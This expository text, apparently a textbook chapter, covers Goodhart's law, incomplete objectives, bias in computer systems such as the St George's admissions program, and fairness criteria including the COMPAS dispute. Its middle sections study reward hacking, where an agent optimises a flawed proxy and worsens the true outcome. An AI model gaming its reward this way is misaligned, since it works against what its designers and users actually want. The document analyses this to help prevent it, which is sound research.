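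The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with different goals. For example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. In colonial India, British officials supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them for the reward. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, but offers less help against it than against the other mechanisms. Keeping the measure secret may work, at least against opponents who are not far more intelligent than the people hiding it.

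### When an objective leaves something out

A measure can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave out things that people value, as in Kerr's case. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when such an omission does serious damage. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint limits how high the attributes can all be at once. A robot is given an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective indefinitely.

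One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. With illustrative starting values, and a rule that no attribute can fall below zero, the result looks like this:

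| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because the feed started with too little revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting level. The robot keeps optimising because any remaining diversity takes up attention that could bring in more revenue.

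In the table, utility falls no further than 14.1 because the attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with lower floors, optimisation can push utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer includes. This requires two conditions. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

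In the model, every attribute also competes with the others for the same limited resources, but many omitted values do not compete in this way. A chess program's objective does not mention its opponent's health, for example, but the program gains nothing on the board by damaging it. The robot in the theorem also pursues one objective without limit, whereas real designers change objectives or stop the system. The theorem therefore gives designers a reason to look for valuable things that the system could use up, but it does not show how often an incomplete objective does harm.

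Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could leave unchanged every attribute that its objective does not mention, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of those attributes. Or people could change the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because a robot might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain on its objective, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

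They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, so it reduces an attribute omitted from its objective only to get more of one that is included. People can then gain by repeatedly choosing an objective with the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. The proof also assumes that the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, which is the same condition Wiener set.

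An objective can also go wrong because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that has to pass through a useful intermediate stage to reach its real goal. Suppose the agent receives M points for reaching the goal but then has to wait about 100 steps, so it averages about M/100 per step. If the designer also gives it M/20 for each step at the intermediate stage, an agent that stays there receives about five times as much and never reaches the goal. The theorem applies to one constructed example, in which a small error in the reward is enough to ruin the result.

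### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true outcome worse. Each reward function gives every policy π an expected total, J(π). Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A switch between these two policies then improves the proxy and worsens the true reward.

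Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because leaving out the kitchen never makes it rank two choices in the opposite order to their true values.

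This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns 1.2 true points but 0.8 proxy points. If it always cleans just the attic, it earns 1 point on each measure. Training on the proxy would favour the attic, and the owner would lose 0.2 true points.

Random mixtures of policies make almost every other proxy fail in the same way. Suppose that by the true reward some policy is worth as much as a 70 percent chance of the best policy and a 30 percent chance of the worst, while by the proxy it is worth only a 40 percent chance of the best and a 60 percent chance of the worst. A mixture with a 55 percent chance of the best and a 45 percent chance of the worst is then worse than that policy by the true reward but better by the proxy. Such conflicts are impossible only if both rewards give every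 policy the same value on this scale, and therefore rank all policies alike.

That argument applies only to a robot that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same conclusion for robots without memory, in settings with finitely many states and actions. The only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from a reward that is the same for every policy and so gives the robot nothing to learn from. The potential-based bonuses from the previous section preserve the ranking, so they are safe. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those with very little randomness. But if the robot has a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some useful proxy is always safe even though it doesn't rank them all exactly as the true reward does.

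Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". If a robot learning to wash dishes could solve climate change, a proxy that rated this below clean dishes would count as hackable, even though training would almost certainly never find the behaviour. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice. As evidence that trouble does occur, they cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of nine settings, using flawed proxies they had built by hand for the purpose.

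*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a lower bar for safety. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. If the starting feed in the table above is the base policy, a utility of 14.1 would fall below that threshold, but a drop from 20 to 18 would not, even though the system would already be making things worse.

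### Ranking by engagement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose their example because social media companies rank posts by engagement, computed from users' behaviour. The two researchers considered it perhaps the clearest case of harm from a misaligned proxy. But a feed full of angry posts does not by itself prove that the ranking is at fault, because the system may only reflect what users choose to read.

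Researchers therefore have to compare what real users see with and without the ranking. Twitter's staff and academic collaborators did this by randomly assigning about two million users to a feed with the newest posts first. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that they found the usual ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. They did not find that it amplified extreme groups. The experiment shows that ranking affects what people see, but it does not show whether they like the result.

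In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In a preregistered audit, they collected each user's engagement-ranked and newest-first feeds. The engagement-ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

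This is good evidence that engagement was a poor proxy for what Twitter's users said they wanted from political posts, at least before the company became X. The audit did not measure whether engagement had been a better guide before Twitter began to rank by it, so it does not show a collapse in Goodhart's sense. It also does not establish a specification error, because the ranking may have worked as intended if Twitter wanted advertising revenue more than satisfied users.

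Milli and colleagues also examined ranking posts by users' stated preferences. Users would see less anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents, but possibly more posts that agreed with their existing views. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy.

### If every objective is a proxy

Goodhart's law may seem to rule out every objective, because any objective a computer can calculate stands for something it cannot. Read that way, the law doesn't help a designer choose an objective. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) comes close to accepting this reading, as its title suggests, but it also proposes ways to reduce the harm from overemphasis on metrics.

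The objection works against a literal reading of Strathern's sentence, but less well against the mechanisms, which imply different outcomes for different proxies. If a proxy's errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates a better option on average, and the main problem is that the chosen option tends to fall short of its score. If the errors are thick-tailed, the options with the highest scores may be the worst choices. A value omitted from the objective is much more at risk if the system can trade it for something the objective includes. A measure needs more protection when people can profit from corrupting it, as Campbell saw in Chicago. Manheim and Garrabrant add that how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

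Some proxies are bad even before anyone optimises them, such as the cost of a patient's care when it is used to measure how much care the patient needs. A designer who blamed Goodhart's law for this would look for the wrong fault. Optimising the proxy less strongly would not help, because it was wrong from the start.

The mechanisms are hard to use in advance. To know whether the errors have a thick tail, a designer has to compare the proxy with the true value, and people use proxies because the true value is hard to observe. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also warns that tests before deployment can miss changes that the system will cause once people use it.

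*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a partial solution to the first difficulty, at least for the regressional mechanism. One proxy is optimised, and a second proxy with independent errors is used to estimate the true value of the choice. Milli and colleagues could use their survey answers as a second measure of this sort because Twitter was ranking posts by engagement. A platform that began to rank posts by those answers would need another check.

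## Bias as unfair treatment by computer systems

A bad proxy can be equally bad for everyone, but when a system's failures fall on particular groups of people, writers usually call the problem bias. The word also has two technical meanings that don't imply unfairness, so people can easily misunderstand each other.

### Three meanings of one word

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" to mean the assumptions a learning program needs to go beyond its examples. In a later survey of research on the subject, Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, "other than strict consistency with the instances".

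Suppose the imaginary bank records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they own a home, have a steady job and have borrowed before. That makes eight types of applicant. The records cover only six of them, some of which always repay while the others always default. A program that accepts any rule consistent with the records is left with four rules, because each of the two missing types might repay or default. For either missing type, two of the four rules predict repayment and two predict default. More generally, if k types are missing, there are 2ᵏ consistent rules, and half of them predict repayment for any one missing type. To predict what a missing type will do, the program therefore needs a further assumption, for example that simpler rules are more likely to be right.

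In statistics, bias is the average error of an estimate, E[θ̂] − θ, where θ is the true value and θ̂ is the estimate. The third meaning of bias is unfair treatment.

The bank could have any one of these three kinds of bias without the others. Suppose it lends to the thousand applicants with the highest incomes. First, a learning program might estimate incomes from bank statements by assuming that income is proportional to regular deposits, which is a bias in Mitchell's sense. If the assumption is true and the program's overestimates and underestimates balance out within every group, the program is neither statistically biased nor unfair. Second, a program that learns nothing might add up payslips, but with a mistake that makes every total 5 percent too low. The totals are statistically biased, but the same thousand people get loans because the order of applicants does not change. Third, the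 bank might get everyone's exact income from the tax office, so that it has nothing to learn or estimate, and then move all applicants with foreign surnames to the bottom of the list. This is unfair even though every figure is correct.

An average can also hide unfair errors. If the bank overestimates the incomes of 900 applicants by 20 a month and underestimates those of 100 recent immigrants by 180, its average error is zero. A statistician who checked only that average would find no bias, although some immigrants would be refused loans because the bank underestimated their incomes.

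### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between the staff who read the forms. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote rules to mimic them. In 1979 both the program and the human selectors assessed that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

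*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives the number of applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School as about 2,000 a year, while IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70 percent of those, so the first screening mattered more than the interview. The application form did not ask about race, but the screening program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

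In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out what the program did with this information. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open door and seeing a junior administrator, William Evans, processing an application. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Low scores were better, and Evans told him the school would interview the white man and reject the non-white woman. The 18-point gap matches the penalties that investigators later found, which IEEE Spectrum gives as 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

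Others had already had a chance to stop the program. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Collier says that when he told Franglen the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse."

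Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated racial discrimination. The Commission's *Medical school admissions* (1988) came out on 25 February. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's medical school*). The inquiry found that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. That is 3 percent of 2,000 applicants, and equal to 12 percent of the roughly 500 interviews. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

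Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The 1979 test is weak evidence for this. If the program and the selectors disagreed about 5 to 10 percent of 2,000 applicants, they disagreed about 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 who may have suffered discrimination. The program could have discriminated noticeably more or less than the selectors and still have passed.

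Better evidence is that Franglen based the rules on the selectors' own decisions. Similar discrimination appeared elsewhere. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get in (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74), even after accounting for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. St George's had a better record than most London schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School.

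The program therefore met its specification and discriminated. Franglen had wanted it to reproduce the selectors' decisions, and reproducing them more accurately would not have made it fairer. If the school wanted the best future doctors, those decisions were a bad proxy. The program's consistency did not help either, because applicants with foreign names could no longer hope for a selector who ignored surnames. But it did make the discrimination easier to prove, because Collier could change two entries and see the score change, which nobody can do with a human selector.

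### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) examines 17 systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law. It calls a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, in which a shopper who avoids damaged fruit has a harmless bias. Discrimination is unfair, in their account, if the system denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) credits Friedman and Nissenbaum with pioneering the analysis of bias in computer systems.

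They illustrated this with an automated credit adviser. The adviser is biased if it regularly gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, because a lender has good reason to avoid them. If a random glitch corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, that applicant has suffered unfairly, but the next victim could be anyone, so the system is unreliable rather than biased.

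A system can also fail systematically without being unfair. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile batteries tracked Iraqi Scuds using an internal clock. The clock counted tenths of a second, but the computer's stored value for a tenth was about one ten-millionth of a second too small. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. A Scud that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted that the error was systematic and its results terrible, but did not call it bias because it involved no unfairness. The soldiers at Dhahran were in more danger than soldiers near a recently restarted battery, but not because of any characteristic of their own.

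The airline reservation systems Sabre and Apollo are a harder case, because their owners intended the bias. American Airlines owned Sabre and United owned Apollo, and travel agents used both to book flights on all airlines. The systems favoured connections on which the passenger stayed with one airline. If a traveller flew American from Phoenix to New York and then needed a flight to London, Sabre ranked American's London flight above British Airways', other things being equal, although the traveller had to change planes either way. Each screen showed only two to five options, and agents made about 90 percent of their bookings from the first screen.

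Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the preferential display of its flights was the competitive reason for creating the system. American therefore had no specification error to correct. Under the definition the system could still be biased, because it put foreign airlines with few flights inside the United States at a disadvantage. It also misled travellers, who had reason to think that an independent agent was showing them their best options. The definition covers unfair treatment whether or not a system's makers intended it. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a later criticism that the word "bias" makes harm look like an accident, but Friedman and Nissenbaum did not use the word that way.

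### Three sources of bias

They sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from people and institutions and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Emergent bias appears only when real people use the system, often long after its designers have finished. Their subcategories and examples, some of them imagined, were these:

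| Category | Where the bias comes from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preexisting | Individuals with influence over the design | A loan adviser marks down addresses in poor districts because its client wants to avoid the people there |
| Preexisting | Society at large | Educational software appeals more to boys than to girls |
| Technical | Limits of the equipment | A small screen hides most flights, so the ranking decides which ones agents book |
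| Technical | An algorithm that ignores its context | A scheduler sends waiting planes off in alphabetical order of airline |
| Technical | Faulty random numbers | A lottery for a scarce drug favours people near the end of the database |
| Technical | Formalising human constructs | A program gives legal advice as if the law were never open to interpretation |
| Emergent | New knowledge in society | A program that advises on AIDS treatment cannot take in new discoveries |
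| Emergent | Users with different expertise | A cash machine relies on written instructions where many people cannot read |
| Emergent | Users with different values | A learning game rewards competition, but its pupils grew up to value cooperation |

St George's belongs in the first category, whether the selectors' prejudices were their own or society's. A designer who checks only for coding mistakes is likely to miss such a bias, because the program is doing what its designer asked.

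Two of the other subcategories come close to specification error. One is formalising human constructs, which Friedman and Nissenbaum described as quantifying the qualitative, making the continuous discrete, or formalising the nonformal. The imaginary bank did this with "good lending". Their example was a program that advises defendants on whether to accept a plea bargain, and treats the law as a set of unambiguous rules. The program might predict an ordinary case well, but a woman who stole food for her children might do better before a judge with some discretion than the program predicts, because it cannot represent mercy. If its designers wanted good advice for all defendants, they made a specification error. The error is also a bias if the bad advice goes mainly to people whose cases depend on discretion, and if those people have a fair claim to advice as good as everyone else's.

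In the other case, the users' values differ from those the designers assumed. The learning game may have had a good specification for the pupils its designers had in mind, who enjoyed competing with each other. When a school gives it to children who prefer to work together, they get less out of it, although neither the program nor its objective has changed. The game still does what its designers wanted, but not what the teachers and pupils want. Whether this is a specification error depends on whether the school became responsible for the specification by choosing the game. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, the game is biased either way, because it puts a group of pupils at a disadvantage without a good reason.

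### The match, the scheduler and the statute

Friedman and Nissenbaum applied their framework to three systems in more detail. The first was the National Resident Match Program, which assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs. Students and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm matches them. Critics said it favoured the hospitals whenever the two sides' preferences conflicted.

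Suppose Ann prefers hospital A to hospital B, and Ben prefers B to A, while A prefers Ben and B prefers Ann. No student and hospital are each other's first choice, so the algorithm next tried the students' second choices against the hospitals' first choices. It sent Ann to B and Ben to A, which gave both hospitals the student they preferred and both students the hospital they liked less. If the algorithm had tried the students' first choices against the hospitals' second choices before this step, both students would have got the hospital they preferred. The order of the steps, which looks like a programming detail, determines whether the students' or the hospitals' preferences take priority.

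The match also developed an emergent bias against couples. Few women attended medical school when it began in the 1950s, so its designers had little reason to think about two students who wanted jobs in the same city. As more women became doctors, more students married each other, and placing every student separately began to put these couples at a disadvantage.

Rural hospitals consistently filled fewer of their posts than city hospitals, and some critics concluded that the match was biased against them. Friedman and Nissenbaum disagreed because the algorithm ignored geography and used only the rankings, and they thought it reasonable for employers' and employees' choices to determine who works where. They conceded that reasonable people might differ.

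A theorem that the economist Alvin Roth published in 1986 supports part of their view. A match is stable if no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Roth proved that a hospital with unfilled posts in one stable match gets exactly the same students in every other stable match. Switching to another stable algorithm, whether it favoured the students or favoured the hospitals even more, would not send such a rural hospital any more doctors. The shortage comes from the rankings, but that does not show that it is acceptable, and a government that wanted doctors in the countryside could pay them to go there.

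The second system was a scheduler that Fernando Corbató proposed in the 1960s for time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. It ran each new command for a short time. If the command didn't finish, it moved to a queue for longer jobs, which the computer ran only when there were no new commands. A job that still didn't finish moved to a third queue with even lower priority. People editing text got quick responses, while someone with a long calculation could in principle wait all day.

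Friedman and Nissenbaum judged this unfair. They argued that shoppers accept an express checkout but would object if anyone with fewer than ten items could always push ahead of everyone with more. They classed the bias as technical because it came from an attempt to solve a technical problem.

There is also a reasonable case for running short jobs first. If one 60-minute job and ten one-minute jobs arrive together, and the long job goes first, users wait an average of 65 minutes for a result. With the short jobs first, the average falls to about 11 minutes, and the owner of the long job waits 70 minutes instead of 60. Many people would call that fair. But this calculation applies only if the short jobs run out. If new ones keep arriving, the long job may never finish, and the shoppers' complaint becomes much stronger.

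Corbató told Friedman and Nissenbaum that some users with long jobs got round the scheduler by stopping a job by hand and restarting it a moment later. The system then treated each piece as a new command and ran it at once. The scheduler used a command's newness as a proxy for its shortness. The users exploited this proxy much as the program Eurisko had exploited the rules about crew sizes, but they were trying to escape a rule that treated them badly.

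For the third system, researchers at Imperial College London translated the British Nationality Act of 1981 into a computer program. Under the Act, a woman was the mother of all her children, but a man was the father only of his legitimate ones. A child of unmarried parents therefore had a British parent in law if the mother was British, but not if only the father was. The program reproduced these rules faithfully, so it contained a preexisting bias from Parliament that the programmers could not have removed without getting the law wrong.

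### The question the definition leaves open

All these verdicts depend on the word "unfairly", which the definition explains only in terms of "unreasonable or inappropriate" grounds. The definition can therefore seem to leave the main question unanswered. Two people can accept it and agree on every fact about the scheduler, but still disagree about whether the scheduler is biased.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's answer is mainly in their discussion of the rural hospitals. They admitted that bias is not always easy to distinguish from discrimination with a rational basis, but said which they thought this case was, and why. They also compared freedom from bias with reliability, accuracy and efficiency, which designers may never fully achieve but can still be expected to meet to a reasonable standard. This is a fair defence of a working tool, since engineers made bridges safer without first agreeing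 on how much risk is acceptable. But people who measure a bridge's strength usually agree on what they are measuring, whereas the critics of the residency match disagreed about what they were measuring.

At St George's, nobody had to decide whether the grounds for discrimination were unfair, because the Race Relations Act of 1976 had already made them illegal. Where no law or settled opinion exists, somebody has to supply a moral standard. The philosopher Brey (1998) proposed one in *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*. He praised the typology as revealing and well supported, and knew of no other systematic study of how computer systems violate justice. But it classified biases by their causes, and he wanted to classify them by their political effects.

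To judge when a bias is serious, Brey used the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that people need whatever their plans in life, such as rights, opportunities and income. He thought access to computer systems was increasingly important in the same way. A bias against some users is serious, he argued, if they gain significantly less in primary goods from the system than other users do, or lose significantly more. The system is unjust if these users also have no alternative available without a significant sacrifice. Society must then either redesign the system or change the arrangements around it.

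Brey's test gives a designer more guidance, and it can lead to different verdicts. The scheduler made a few researchers wait some hours. Unless the delay harmed their careers, they probably lost too little for Brey to call the system unjust, although Friedman and Nissenbaum called it biased. His test also has disputed terms, since somebody has to decide how large a loss is "significant", and many philosophers reject Rawls's theory. Brey wrote that choosing which effects of a design to study "already implies a moral position". Later computer scientists tried to replace the disputed terms with mathematical conditions, which raised other difficulties.

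### Value-sensitive design

Designers can judge a system by other values besides freedom from bias. Friedman developed this idea into value-sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account throughout the design process. The method took shape in the mid-1990s, and the book she edited in 1997, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, covered privacy and human agency as well as bias. Simon and colleagues describe the method as having three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they work.

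In a conceptual investigation, designers identify the values at stake and the people the system affects, including those who never use it. At St George's, the program served its users, the admissions staff, well. The applicants did not use it, so a designer who consulted only users would not have heard from them.

In an empirical investigation, designers use surveys, interviews, observation and experiments to find out what people value and what they do, which may differ from what they say. Franglen studied his colleagues' behaviour closely, but he treated it as a model to copy. Comparing it with the school's professed standards might have shown him that something was wrong.

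In a technical investigation, designers ask which values a design supports or obstructs, or build a design to support the values they have chosen. The decision to infer race from surnames would have come up in such an investigation, because the form did not supply race and somebody had to write code to obtain it.

The method does not determine which values should take priority. Franglen's colleagues might have told an interviewer that they saw nothing wrong with their choices, and a designer who recorded this would still have had to decide whether to build the program. The method also takes time and money, and Simon and colleagues admit that the interdisciplinary teams it calls for can be hard to run. Its advantage is that designers face the decision before the system is in use, when the people it might hurt can still object.

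Simon and colleagues found that researchers on fairness in machine learning often cited this work, but that many concentrated on preexisting bias, which enters a model through its data, and paid less attention to technical and emergent bias. A check of past data could have revealed the penalty for foreign names in St George's admissions, but it would not have revealed that travel agents rarely look past the first screen.

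## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

In the 2010s computer scientists tried to settle what counts as unfair by proposing fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions on a system's decisions or errors across groups. Educational testers had tried this half a century earlier. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests these institutions relied on broke the law.

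### The test-fairness debate

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the first quantitative definition of test bias to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service. In 1966 she proposed drawing the line that best predicts all students' college grades from their test scores. She called a test biased for a group if the line's predictions were consistently too high or too low for its members. If the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for a certain score, but students from one group with that score average 2.8, an admissions office that relies on the line will underrate them.

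Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, although the grades may have been more biased than the test.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still be used unfairly. He wanted colleges to admit people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 50 of 100 applicants from one group would succeed and 30 of 100 from another, a college that admits 50 from the first group should admit 30 from the second. With an imperfect test and a single pass mark, it will often admit fewer than 30 from the second, because predicted grades vary less than real ones, so fewer members of the lower-scoring group clear a high mark. Thorndike was willing to use a different pass mark for each group.

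Richard Darlington put both ideas into the same terms that year. He asked how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership. Suppose the correlation between group and college success is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and success is 0.5. The criteria he compared then give four different answers:

| Criterion | Fair correlation between group and test score | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
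| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score beyond what success explains | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No link at all | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's criterion allows this rather weak test to correlate more strongly with group membership than success does. Darlington proved that Cleary's criterion and Thorndike's agree only if the test predicts success perfectly (a correlation of 1 instead of 0.5) or if success is uncorrelated with group membership (0 instead of 0.2). Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that his translation of the criteria into correlations also requires the variables to follow a joint normal distribution.

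By 1976 researchers who studied testing had defined several of the fairness criteria that machine learning researchers use today. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a college should admit the same proportion of the applicants who would succeed in each group, a condition that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) later made popular among computer scientists. Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, the condition that admitted students should succeed at the same rate in every group.

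Research then almost stopped. Nobody had found a way to choose between the criteria, and Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that these values had to be dealt with explicitly. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress settled this version of the question ten years later by banning the practice.

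### Fairness as a limit on an objective

A tester could use a fairness criterion to judge a finished test, but designers of machine learning systems can also build one into the system. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to do this: changing the data before training, changing how the model learns, or changing its outputs afterwards.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote fairness as a constraint on the objective. Their principle was that a system should treat similar people similarly. For each person x, the system chooses M(x), the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A function d(x, y) states how different two people are for the task at hand. The system must then

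minimise the expected loss E[L(x, a)], subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people,

where a is the outcome and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants to the imaginary bank are 0.1 apart and one has an 80 percent chance of a loan, the other must have at least 70 percent. Within such limits the bank can pursue profit as hard as it likes.

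Dwork and colleagues thought that equal approval rates for each group, known as statistical parity, were not enough for fairness. A bank could approve 60 percent of immigrants and 60 percent of everyone else, but deliberately pick the immigrants least likely to repay and later use their defaults to justify refusing loans to immigrants.

The function d is hard to choose because somebody has to decide how alike two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues called justifying this function one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Group criteria such as equal error rates avoid the problem because they require only counts of decisions and outcomes. A dispute over such counts soon made the subject widely known.

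### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, courts used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the scores from 2013 and 2014, which it had obtained through a public records request. It treated any score above 4 as high risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are a poor record of crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts, from which the percentages follow:

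| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate: share of the group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share rated high risk among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share rated low risk among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
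| Predictive value: share who reoffended among those rated high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe answered that the right test was whether a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, not whether error rates were equal, and the predictive values were close. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

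ProPublica and Northpointe were both counting the same 805 black defendants, who were rated high risk but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45 percent. Northpointe in effect divided it by the 2,174 black defendants rated high risk, which gives 37 percent. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23 and 41 percent, so by Northpointe's measure a high-risk rating was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

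*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its data set, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affects the base rates and predictive values in the table but hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Why both sides could not have what they wanted

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates was no accident. Take a group of n people, a share p of whom will reoffend. The tool correctly flags all of these except the ones it misses, which makes pn(1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the predictive value, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)n people who will not reoffend gives the false positive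 rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60 percent of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in all, if 60 percent of flags are correct | 500 | 300 |
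| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

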